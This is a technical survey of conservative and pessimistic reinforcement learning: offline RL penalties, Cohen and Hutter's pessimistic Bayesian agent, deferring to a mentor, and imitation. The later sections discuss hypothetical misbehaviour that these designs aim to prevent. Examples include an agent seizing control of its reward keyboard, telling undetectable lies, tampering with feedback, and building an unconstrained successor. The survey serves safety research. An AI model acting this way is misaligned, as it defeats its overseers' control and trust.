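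The effect depends on how the learner treats the end of an episode. If it counted no further reward or penalty after a fall, the short run would score −50 and falling would rank as the best option. Li and colleagues removed the terminal steps from the hopper and walker data when training on wrong rewards.

Staying within the data did not always produce good behaviour. All the half-cheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The medium-replay data for the hopper and walker contain many ways to keep going, some of them poor, and agents generally needed the true reward to do well there too. More varied data can therefore make a conservative learner more dependent on a correct reward, even while improving the best policy it could learn.

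Li and colleagues also prove that if the data cover only safe states and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner is very likely to stay safe, whatever the reward labels are. In a preliminary test, they deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents did about as well as those trained with the best specialised safety methods, but still incurred high safety costs on one family of tasks.

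The same tendency is harmful when the data favour the wrong behaviour. For example, patients who recover quickly may have shorter hospital records than patients with complications. If the records don't mark discharge as a success, a conservative learner could favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that a learner can also absorb social biases from its data, and that relabelling the rewards may not remove them. Relabelling may fail because a learner that is unaffected by mistakes in its rewards may also be unaffected by corrections to them.

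### Testing an unknown option instead of avoiding it

Most conservative algorithms produce a fixed policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent should instead adapt to what it observes after deployment. In one of its examples, driving records cover a city's main roads well and a shorter side street poorly. A pessimistic agent always takes the main roads, while an adaptive agent can try the side street and turn back if it is blocked.

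In another example, an agent must leave a room through the only unlocked door of four, using an image that indicates which door it is. A fixed policy that misreads the image can keep trying the same locked door forever, whereas an adaptive policy tries another door.

Ghosh and colleagues treat the problem as one of hidden information. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but the data give it a probability distribution over the possibilities. It maximises its average return over that distribution and updates the probabilities as it acts. They prove that the best policy for this goal generally depends on the agent's history, and that the best fixed policy can have a much lower average return.

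This proposal replaces the worst case with an average and a fixed policy with an adaptive one. The locked-door example only shows a need for the adaptive policy, because an agent that planned for the worst case but could remember failed attempts would also try the other doors. In the side-street example, the choice between the worst case and the average matters as well, because the worst case there is a wasted detour.

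NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", applies this approach to larger tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with a two-armed bandit. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains only pulls of arm 0. The models in an ensemble trained on these data make similar predictions about arm 0, but the ensemble's uncertainty about arm 1 is about ten times larger. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, an agent pulls arm 0 for all 100 turns after deployment, whatever reward arm 1 would give. With no penalty, the agent learns to test arm 1 briefly and then settle on the arm that seems better.

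Suppose the test takes ten pulls and always identifies the better arm. If arm 1's average reward is 0.2, testing loses 3 points out of an expected 50. If its average reward is 0.8, testing gains 30. Ni and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their experiment, with a slight loss when arm 1 was worse and a clear gain when it was better. The comparison favours testing partly because no pull can do lasting damage. If one pull of arm 1 could destroy the machine, the agent could not safely learn this by trying it.

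### How NEUBAY works without a penalty

NEUBAY trains 100 world models and treats each as an equally likely version of the environment. It picks one model for each imagined run. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to identify which version it is in. Without a penalty, Q-values can become far too high.

Long imagined runs reduce this danger. The training target adds up H imagined rewards and uses the Q-function to estimate the rewards after them, discounted by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, the Q-function's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. A longer run relies less on the Q-function and more on the world model, whose errors build up with each step. To limit those errors, NEUBAY stops a run when disagreement among the models exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. MOReL also stops runs where its models disagree, but NEUBAY imposes no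 penalty there and uses the Q-function to estimate the remaining rewards.

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of imagined run length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest runs lasted 256 to 1,000 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened the runs with a stricter stopping rule, scores often fell to near zero because the algorithm badly overestimated values.

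### Where conservatism still wins

NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet reported on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them. But it averaged a lower score than the best conservative method on all four groups of tasks. The gap was widest in AntMaze, where a simulated ant navigates a maze: NEUBAY scored 28.8 and the best conservative model-based method scored 64.9.

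The table averages the D4RL scores that Ni and colleagues report for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. VIPO, a model-based method from 2025 that penalises inconsistent value estimates, had the highest overall average.

| Data | CQL (2020) | MOPO (2020) | VIPO (2025) | NEUBAY (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0 | 25.9 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Medium-replay | 69.5 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Medium | 62.8 | 73.3 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
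| Medium-expert | 100.3 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 115.0 |
| All | 61.6 | 70.3 | 83.6 | 80.1 |

VIPO and NEUBAY score about the same except on medium data. VIPO has the higher overall average, but NEUBAY would lead without one dataset, hopper-medium, where VIPO scored 107.7 and NEUBAY 54.2.

Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 with low-quality data and on 5 of the 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage. On the 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3. Conservative methods therefore have the clearest advantage when the behaviour in the data is reasonable but not varied. Ni and colleagues suggest that current world models represent uncertainty poorly in such cases, and they also suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical uses.

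These scores are weak evidence about adaptation itself. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on a second set of robot tasks. In the AntMaze tasks that NEUBAY could solve at all, however, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that the offline stage should preserve a system's ability to improve, because many systems now continue to learn afterward. If a conservative algorithm gives an action almost no probability, the policy may rarely try it during later training and so never discover that it is good. They favor adaptive policies that remember what has happened, explore uncertain actions and correct their own mistakes.

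They acknowledge the opposing view that offline value estimates are too unreliable to use without conservatism, especially when stakes are high, and accept that a moderate amount may still be necessary. They also note that existing benchmarks seldom measure whether a policy improves after deployment, so the evidence for their position comes largely from small examples and modified tasks.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

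Designers have to set the penalty without knowing the errors it must cover. For continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, CQL adjusts α automatically. The designer instead chooses a target for the gap between the soft maximum and the average recorded value, and training raises α when the gap is above the target. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues used fixed values of α. Designers also have to choose MOPO's λ and MOReL's disagreement threshold.

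A designer can't use an offline algorithm's own predictions to choose how pessimistic to make it. In MOPO, for example, reducing λ, the weight on the uncertainty penalty, can only raise the best penalised return available in the model, so a designer who picked the λ with the highest predicted return would always pick zero.

Researchers often avoid this problem in published work by using live trials. Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset according to the policy's performance in the true environment, which they say is common practice, including for the methods they compare it with. A hospital or power plant could not safely do the same. Benchmark scores therefore reflect well-chosen settings, and a user who has only the records may get worse results. Ni and colleagues propose testing candidate policies in the learned world models instead, but leave this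 for future work. Any errors that the models have in common would also affect such a test.

An excessive penalty makes the agent copy its data. In CQL, the penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour eventually outweighs any gain in reward, and the policy reproduces the data's mixture of good and bad actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance on mixtures of random and expert data fell as the share of random data rose. In MOReL, if the threshold is so strict that every action leads to HALT, the agent has little basis for choosing between actions.

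Ni and colleagues measured how much pessimism lowered performance by adding penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY. On the D4RL robot tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score of 80.1, but the largest cut it to 57.4. Heavy penalties did the most harm on low-quality data, where the agent had the most to gain by departing from the recorded behaviour. On hopper-medium, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The datasets that benefited most each needed a different penalty, so a designer could not simply reuse a setting that had worked on another dataset.

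## A Bayesian agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for the open world, where, unlike in a benchmark, a system that fails may not get a second attempt. They ignored how much computation its decisions would require so that they could study what caution can guarantee in principle.

### One history with no resets

The agent's actions, observations and rewards form a single sequence that never ends or restarts. Cohen and Hutter also drop the Markov property, the usual assumption in offline learning that only the current state and action affect what happens next. The next observation may depend on the entire history, and the agent may never face the same situation twice. An action that the agent has seen a mentor take safely could still do harm later.

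This setting comes from universal artificial intelligence, a theory about an ideal agent called AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. No other agent has a higher average, though some may do better in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove without the Markov property.

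Irreversible mistakes are a large part of the difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent risks a great loss whether or not it tries the action. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent certain to learn the best policy in every such environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Cohen and Hutter therefore require only that their agent do at least as well as a mentor, who does the exploring.

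The agent's hypotheses are a countable set of world-models, which means they fit on a numbered list that may never end. One example is the set of all worlds that a computer program can simulate. Each world-model starts with a positive weight, and Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is on the list.

### How the agent chooses

At every timestep the agent does the following:

1. It multiplies the weight of each world-model by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation and reward, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
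2. It keeps the world-models with the most weight until their combined weight exceeds the designer's threshold, β.
3. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value across the models it has kept. Call that value Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and works out the return X that such a mentor would earn in such a world.
5. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the first action of its own policy.

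Returns here are discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 0.7 gives a return of 0.7. Suppose Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If X is 0.7 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers when Z is below 0.2, which has a 10% chance of happening. X can't exceed Y by more than 1, so the chance of deferral from this comparison alone is at most 50%.

Because of the random draw in step 4, the agent doesn't stop deferring to its mentor too early. As long as some plausible world remains in which the mentor would do much better, the agent will sometimes draw that world, defer and learn from what happens.

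Many other algorithms ask for help when they are uncertain, and some rely on an overseer to spot danger and step in. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs only a mentor whose own actions don't cause disasters. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains why such a mentor is easier to find than an overseer who can spot danger. A person may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, even if they wouldn't recognise the danger on seeing it.

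### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent will never be the first to make an event, E, happen. E can be any property of a history that ends in an action. For example, if the agent runs a dam, E could be the opening of the emergency gates, which nobody has opened since the agent started. The theorem's proof uses an imaginary world.

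Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then pays a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, both worlds give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so step 1 multiplies their weights by the same factor. The ratio between the weights, c_E, therefore stays constant until E happens, and no amount of data before then can rule out μ_E. For example, if μ_E starts with a thousandth of the true world's weight, it still has a thousandth after a billion steps without E.

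Suppose the agent has kept μ_E in its set. Any policy that opens the gates at the current step earns no reward in μ_E, so its pessimistic value is 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not open the gates itself.

What remains is to show that μ_E stays in the set. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so it can't leave out a model that weighs more than that. The weight of μ_E falls only if the weight of μ falls with it. A run of misleading observations can lower the weight of the true world, but large falls are unlikely. When the agent observes the true world, the expected value of 1 divided by that world's weight stays constant, and a standard inequality then shows that the weight has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its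 starting value. Putting these together gives the theorem:

probability that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world.

The designer doesn't have to think of E in advance. All the failures this proof covers have the same cause, a large fall in the weight of the true world, so one value of β protects against every event whose c_E is at least as large as the value used to set β. The failure probability applies to all those events together.

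The set of world-models must include μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can check within slightly tighter limits. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on the time and memory required to recognise the disaster, but does not need to describe the disaster.

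If E is "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take", a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take such an action, provided that a program can check for E within the limits. The agent also has no reason to bring E about as a step toward later reward, because no plan can earn any pessimistic value after E. This is stronger protection than a ban on E, which could leave the agent with a motive to find a way around the ban.

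### How close to 1 must β be?

Suppose the true world starts with a weight of 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, so their product is 0.00001. For the formula to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, 1 − β can be at most 1% of that product, or 0.0000001, so β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.99, the formula only limits the failure probability to at most 1,000, which is no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

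More complex events make this worse. Assume a world's starting weight halves with every extra bit in its description, as in the usual weighting for AIXI. A c_E of 0.001 then corresponds to an event that takes about 10 bits to describe. An event that takes 100 bits has a c_E of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the same 1% limit requires 1 − β to be at most about 8 × 10⁻³⁵.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the small starting weight of the true world is less of a problem than it seems. The mentor could choose all the actions for a long initial period, and the weights at the end could serve as the new starting weights. If this raised w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5, the first example would need a β of only 0.999995. However, the initial period wouldn't improve c_E, because observations change the weights of μ and μ_E together, so learning wouldn't reduce the extra pessimism needed to guard against a complicated disaster.

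### When the rewards themselves are in doubt

Another argument for pessimism is the risk of wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward. Cohen (2023) argues in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably have the incentive and ability to do this, with catastrophic results.

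In a hypothetical case, operators watch the agent and type in its reward. Two hypotheses fit the record equally well. Under one, the reward is the operators' satisfaction, and under the other it is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. Ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard hypothesis but only 0.1 under the satisfaction hypothesis, because it would appall the operators. If the keyboard hypothesis has a weight of 0.8, seizing the keyboard averages 0.82, so an agent that maximizes average reward will do it instead of working. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 keeps both hypotheses, scores the takeover at the lower value of 0.1 and goes on working.

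An agent that averages over hypotheses might also seize the keyboard as an experiment, to find out which hypothesis is true. A pessimist has no such motive if it expects the experiment to go badly under one of them. This protection works only if the benign hypothesis is among the kept models. Because that hypothesis is simple and fits the data well, a much lower β than the theorem requires is enough to keep it. Cohen and Hutter offer the argument as a plausible motivation and do not consider the matter settled.

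### Matching the mentor without copying the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes close to or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring falls toward 0.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy kept earning noticeably more than the agent's. Step 4 would then keep producing values of X above Y, so the agent would keep deferring with at least some minimum probability. Each time it deferred, it would observe the results of the mentor's actions, and the models it keeps would become accurate about the mentor's policy. The pessimistic value of that policy would rise to nearly its real value. The agent could then follow the policy without help, and since it always picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, the gap would close.

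Both results describe the limit as the agent's history grows forever. The agent can make infinitely many requests even as its probability of deferring falls toward 0, for example if that probability is 1/t at step t. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that wrecks the dam on its first day only has to match what the mentor could earn with a wrecked dam. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* criticises such standards for permitting catastrophic errors as long as the agent does well afterward. Cohen and Hutter rely on the safety theorem for protection against early disasters.

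Even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't just copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that for any β the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half, which means it averages more than 0.75.

Discounting forces the agent to choose heads more than half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, strict alternation that begins with tails has a value of only 0.737, because the better reward always comes a step later. To keep the value of its policy near 0.75 from every point onward, the agent must make up for each tails with extra heads. An observer who compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one will therefore eventually become 99% certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would be unlikely ever to become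 that certain.

This is consistent with the safety theorem, which covers only the action that completes an event that has never happened. "The observer becomes 99% certain" is such an event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent should not take the action that completes it. But with β close enough to 1, the agent probably brings the record just short of 99% certainty, and the mentor's next ordinary coin flip takes it past. The mentor behaves as before, but starts from a history it would have been unlikely to produce alone.

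Real disasters can build up in the same way. An agent could let a reservoir fill through many small decisions, none of which causes a flood, and then defer to a mentor when it is full. A mentor who has always managed the dam safely may never have faced a full reservoir. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this concern about their own design, which requires mentors to avoid disasters even when they take over after other policies have acted.

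### What the proofs assume

**E has to be the action that causes the disaster.** Suppose E is "the town has flooded" and the flood comes an hour after the agent opens the gates. Once the flood is on record, every available action completes a history in which the town has flooded, so every action scores 0 and the agent defers to the mentor. The theorem holds because the mentor formally makes the final choice, but the town has already flooded. To prevent the flood, E must instead be "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to a flood". The theorem allows this event too, but checking for it requires a forecast, which may take far more computation than checking whether the town has flooded and so require a larger class of world-models.

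**The agent's list of possible worlds must include the true world, μ.** This is called the realizability assumption. If μ is missing, its altered copy μ_E is probably missing too. The assumption is easy to accept if the list includes every computable world, but then the agent is impossible to run. A smaller list makes the agent easier to run but may leave out μ.

**Rewards must stay above 0.** Cohen and Hutter require every reward the agent actually receives to be at least some fixed positive amount. The pessimistic value of the agent's policy then eventually rises above 0, so the agent is certain to defer only finitely often. If operators sometimes gave a reward of 0, the safety theorem would still hold, but the agent might never stop asking for help.

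**The theory assumes unlimited computing power.** Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's choices to any desired accuracy by going through every possible future up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the number of futures would have 415 digits.

Cohen and Hutter's performance results include no convergence rate, so they don't limit how long learning takes. An agent that meets them could do worse than its mentor for any finite length of time.

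### Unprecedented good events

The theorem also applies when E is good, such as the first cure for a disease or the first proof of a conjecture. If E is simple enough for β to cover, the agent probably won't cause it before the mentor does, however valuable it would be.

The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar kinds of activity, as the coin-flip example shows. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would often outperform a human. Roughly speaking, an agent with β = 0.99 can act on any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real given its observations, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. But the safety theorem needs a β much closer to 1. In the numerical example above, the agent could rely only on patterns that were 99.99999% certain.

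Michael Cohen has acknowledged that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2020 that a method with no information about human values may not be able to rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is safe at some β and performs at least as well as its mentor at every β, but no theorem shows how far an agent with a safe β can surpass its mentor.

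### Caution without a minimum

Ebtekar and Cohen found a simpler way to get similar guarantees. Their "Golden Handcuffs" agent averages over its hypotheses as AIXI does, but the hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, while the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After long experience of good rewards, trying anything new could, by its own estimate, raise the agent's rewards only a little but lower them a lot. The agent defers whenever the best expected return it can find is −1 or less.

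With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to make the agent defer, even if it would otherwise receive the maximum reward at every step. Unfamiliar situations produce such chances because the agent gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. When something simple to describe happens for the first time, the hypothesis that it starts permanent punishment is also fairly simple, so it gets noticeable weight.

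The resulting theorem is stronger than the 2020 one. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant, the agent's own policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The guarantee has no failure probability and does not depend on the weight of the true world. Each extra bit in the description of E still doubles the required L, the same exponential scaling that c_E introduces for Cohen and Hutter's agent.

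Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the number of early steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far. When T is a million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, though the constants in the bound can be large. The expected number of deferrals for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)), where γ is the discount factor. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.01, the bound is about 460,000.

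The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn, and does so less and less often. Under the schedule used in the proof, with γ = 0.99, each period of mentor control lasts about 230 steps after the first million steps, and the agent has a 1% chance of starting a new one at each step in between. The mentor would still choose about 70% of the actions at that point, and about 4% after a trillion steps. A human could not provide that many actions, so a practical version would need mentor control to decline faster or a trusted program as mentor.

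The design shares the main weaknesses of its predecessor. It is not computable, depends on safe mentors, and blocks good novelty along with bad. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might have no power over the successor.

### Training an adversary to find the worst world

Neither agent can run on a real computer, so the practical question is whether machine learning can imitate what they do. Cohen later proposed replacing the search over world-models with a trained opponent, the adversary. It works in two loops:

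- In the outer loop, the agent acts in the real world and records what happens. The adversary trains a world-model on those records. The model's prediction error may exceed that of the best available model by only a fixed margin. Within that limit, the adversary tries to make the agent's rewards as low as possible.
- In the inner loop, the agent trains inside the adversary's world-model and learns to choose whatever scores well there.

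The margin plays the role of β. The error can be defined as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the whole record, plus a complexity penalty. With that definition, a margin of 6.9 admits models with as little as a thousandth of the best model's weight. A wider margin gives the adversary more models to choose from and makes the agent more cautious.

Cohen uses this scheme to outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not behave in some dangerous way. To rule out lying, for example, the designers supply training data in which every lie earns the minimum reward. The most likely explanation of such data may be that people punish the lies they detect, and an ordinary agent that learned this would have a reason to tell undetectable lies. But the data also fit a model in which every lie earns the minimum, detected or not. If that model is within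 the margin, the adversary can choose it, and undetectable lies then score as badly as detectable ones.

The argument about tampering with feedback has the same structure. Records of failed tampering attempts that were punished fit both a world that punishes only failed attempts and one that punishes every attempt, and the adversary can pick the second. Cohen also argues that training inside the adversary's model deals with unfamiliar situations, because the agent can try a new kind of lie there and be punished before it gets a real opportunity.

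Several steps in this argument are unproven. A neural network would have to represent the concept of lying, including lies that no human could identify, and extend the punishment to them correctly. Nothing guarantees that such a model is simple enough to stay within the margin. The data also can't include even one successful lie that earned a high reward, because it would contradict the rule that every lie earns the minimum. The adversary would then have to add an exception, which makes the model more complex, or drop the rule.

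Training raises another difficulty. In the theorem, the agent evaluates each policy against the worst world for that policy, whereas in the proposal it trains against whichever world the adversary currently offers. An adversary facing an honest agent gains nothing by punishing lies and may lower the reward for honest answers instead. The agent could then drift toward lying until the adversary changes its model again. Nobody has proved that the two will settle into a balance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a related scheme for language models, in which a reward model is trained to give the policy low rewards, and notes that training converges less easily because the reward model keeps changing.

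The adversary may also pick a world whose dangers nobody cares about, such as Cohen's example of one in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. If the margin admits such a world for every possible action, the agent can't act. Cohen suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and argues that an agent too cautious to act would at least fail gracefully. That is true only where doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for an agent in charge of a dam during a storm.

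## Asking for help instead of acting

In the simplest form of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing it has observed indicates which action leads where. Whatever rule it uses to choose, there is a version of the world in which it has at least a one-half chance of ending up in Hell and losing nearly all the available reward. Pessimism doesn't help, because both actions have a worst case of 0.

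*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* groups the ways of dealing with irreversible mistakes by what they assume. Most theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because the environment resets. Some work gives the agent prior knowledge of what is safe. The remaining option is to let the agent ask a mentor. If the mentor knows the way to Heaven, one question is enough. In larger problems, the difficulty is deciding when to ask, since a mentor who must answer at every step is effectively doing the whole task.

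### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that only tries to behave as its mentor would and has no reward to maximise. Its hypotheses are models of the mentor, each of which gives a probability for every action after any history. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the models, using only the actions that the mentor chose.
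2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
4. It picks an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks the mentor to choose.

Here is the calculation for two models and two actions:

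| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 of the mentor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model 2 of the mentor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The imitator asks for help with probability 0.3. It asks only when the models disagree. If both models gave each action a probability of one half, the total would be 1 and the imitator would never ask, no matter how unpredictable the mentor's next move was. If any kept model gives an action a probability of 0, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

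The value of α matters as much as the threshold β did for Cohen and Hutter's agent. If Model 1 has a weight of 0.95 and Model 2 a weight of 0.05, an α of 0.1 drops Model 2 and the imitator stops asking, while an α of 0.01 keeps both models. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight, so α should be far smaller than w.

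While the true model is in the set, the imitator can't make any action much more likely than the mentor would. Suppose Model 1 is correct and the imitator asks for help with probability 0.3. The imitator goes right by itself with probability 0.1, and the mentor goes right in a tenth of the cases where the imitator asks, so the total probability of going right is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, which is 1.3 times the mentor's own. In general, the factor is at most 1 + θ, where θ is the probability of asking. Over ten steps with θ = 0.3, the factors multiply to about 14, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the mentor has at most a 14-in-a-million chance under the imitator. This assumes that the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action.

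Over a long life, the product of the factors can become enormous. The general theorem still limits the probability of events that would be very unlikely under the mentor, but this limit shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the mentor's probability. The limit is therefore useful only for events that are extremely unlikely under the mentor.

### How often the imitator asks

The main result on queries concerns the cubes of the query probabilities. Added up over all time, their expected sum satisfies

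expected sum of θ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. The cube comes from how the imitator learns. If it saw the mentor's choice at every step, the sum of the squared disagreements between its models would be finite. It sees that choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, so each squared term picks up another factor of θ.

Because the sum is finite, the query probability falls toward 0, but the imitator may never stop asking questions, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent. For example, if it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of questions would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and would keep growing without bound. The finite sum does imply that the expected number of questions by step t is at most t^(2/3) times the cube root of the limit above, so the share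 of steps with a question goes to 0.

The constants in these limits are large enough to be a problem. With two actions, a w of 0.01 and an α of 0.0001, which allows a 1% chance of losing the true model, the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ and the limit on the number of questions is about 169,000 × t^(2/3). The second limit exceeds t for the first five quadrillion steps, so until then the imitator could ask at every step and stay within it. Because α has to shrink along with w, the limit on the sum grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w.

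Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. An initial period of mentor control could help here too, but the size of the benefit depends on the rival models. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. The gain is small if each rival model differs from the truth at only one distant step.

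In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of her habits. A client quits after receiving strong evidence that the recommendations no longer match the right pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. The test was favourable because the true mentor was among the models and the same three clients kept coming back.

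After 1,000 steps of one run, the kept models' probabilities for one recommendation to the second client ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%. It still asked for help often with this client, even though it had nearly worked out the client's tastes, because α was only 10⁻¹⁴, which let very improbable models stay in the set.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) propose using the exact imitator to constrain a language model. They could not test the idea because the exact imitator requires too much computation for realistic models.

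### Why a mentor isn't enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that doesn't rely on Bayesian inference. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. A low average risk isn't enough, because an agent with a 0.1% risk per step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They therefore require the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run to approach the mentor's as the planned number of steps grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help goes to 0.

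They first prove that no algorithm can do this in general, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe each time it is taken. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in any other. An agent that acts a million times but has asked in only 100 sections will choose wrongly about half the time in the rest, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. It could solve this version by asking once in every section. But for any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero over longer runs, there is a version with too many sections for it to cover, and its chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

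Assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could master if mistakes were harmless avoids this problem. For example, "brake whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance" describes such a class, provided that the environment can't always present the situation the learner is most unsure about. Each answer from the mentor narrows down the unknown distance, which helps the learner in other situations too. In the construction with the sections, by contrast, the mentor's policy could be any pattern. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a class of policies when there is no catastrophic risk can also learn that class when there is, if a mentor is available.

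### Asking when the state is unfamiliar

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to environments where actions have permanent effects and the agent must also earn reward. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action. The agent then measures the distance from the current state to the nearest earlier state where unfamiliarity led it to ask for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If the distance exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks for help and follows the answer. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action, though it sometimes asks anyway to keep improving its predictions.

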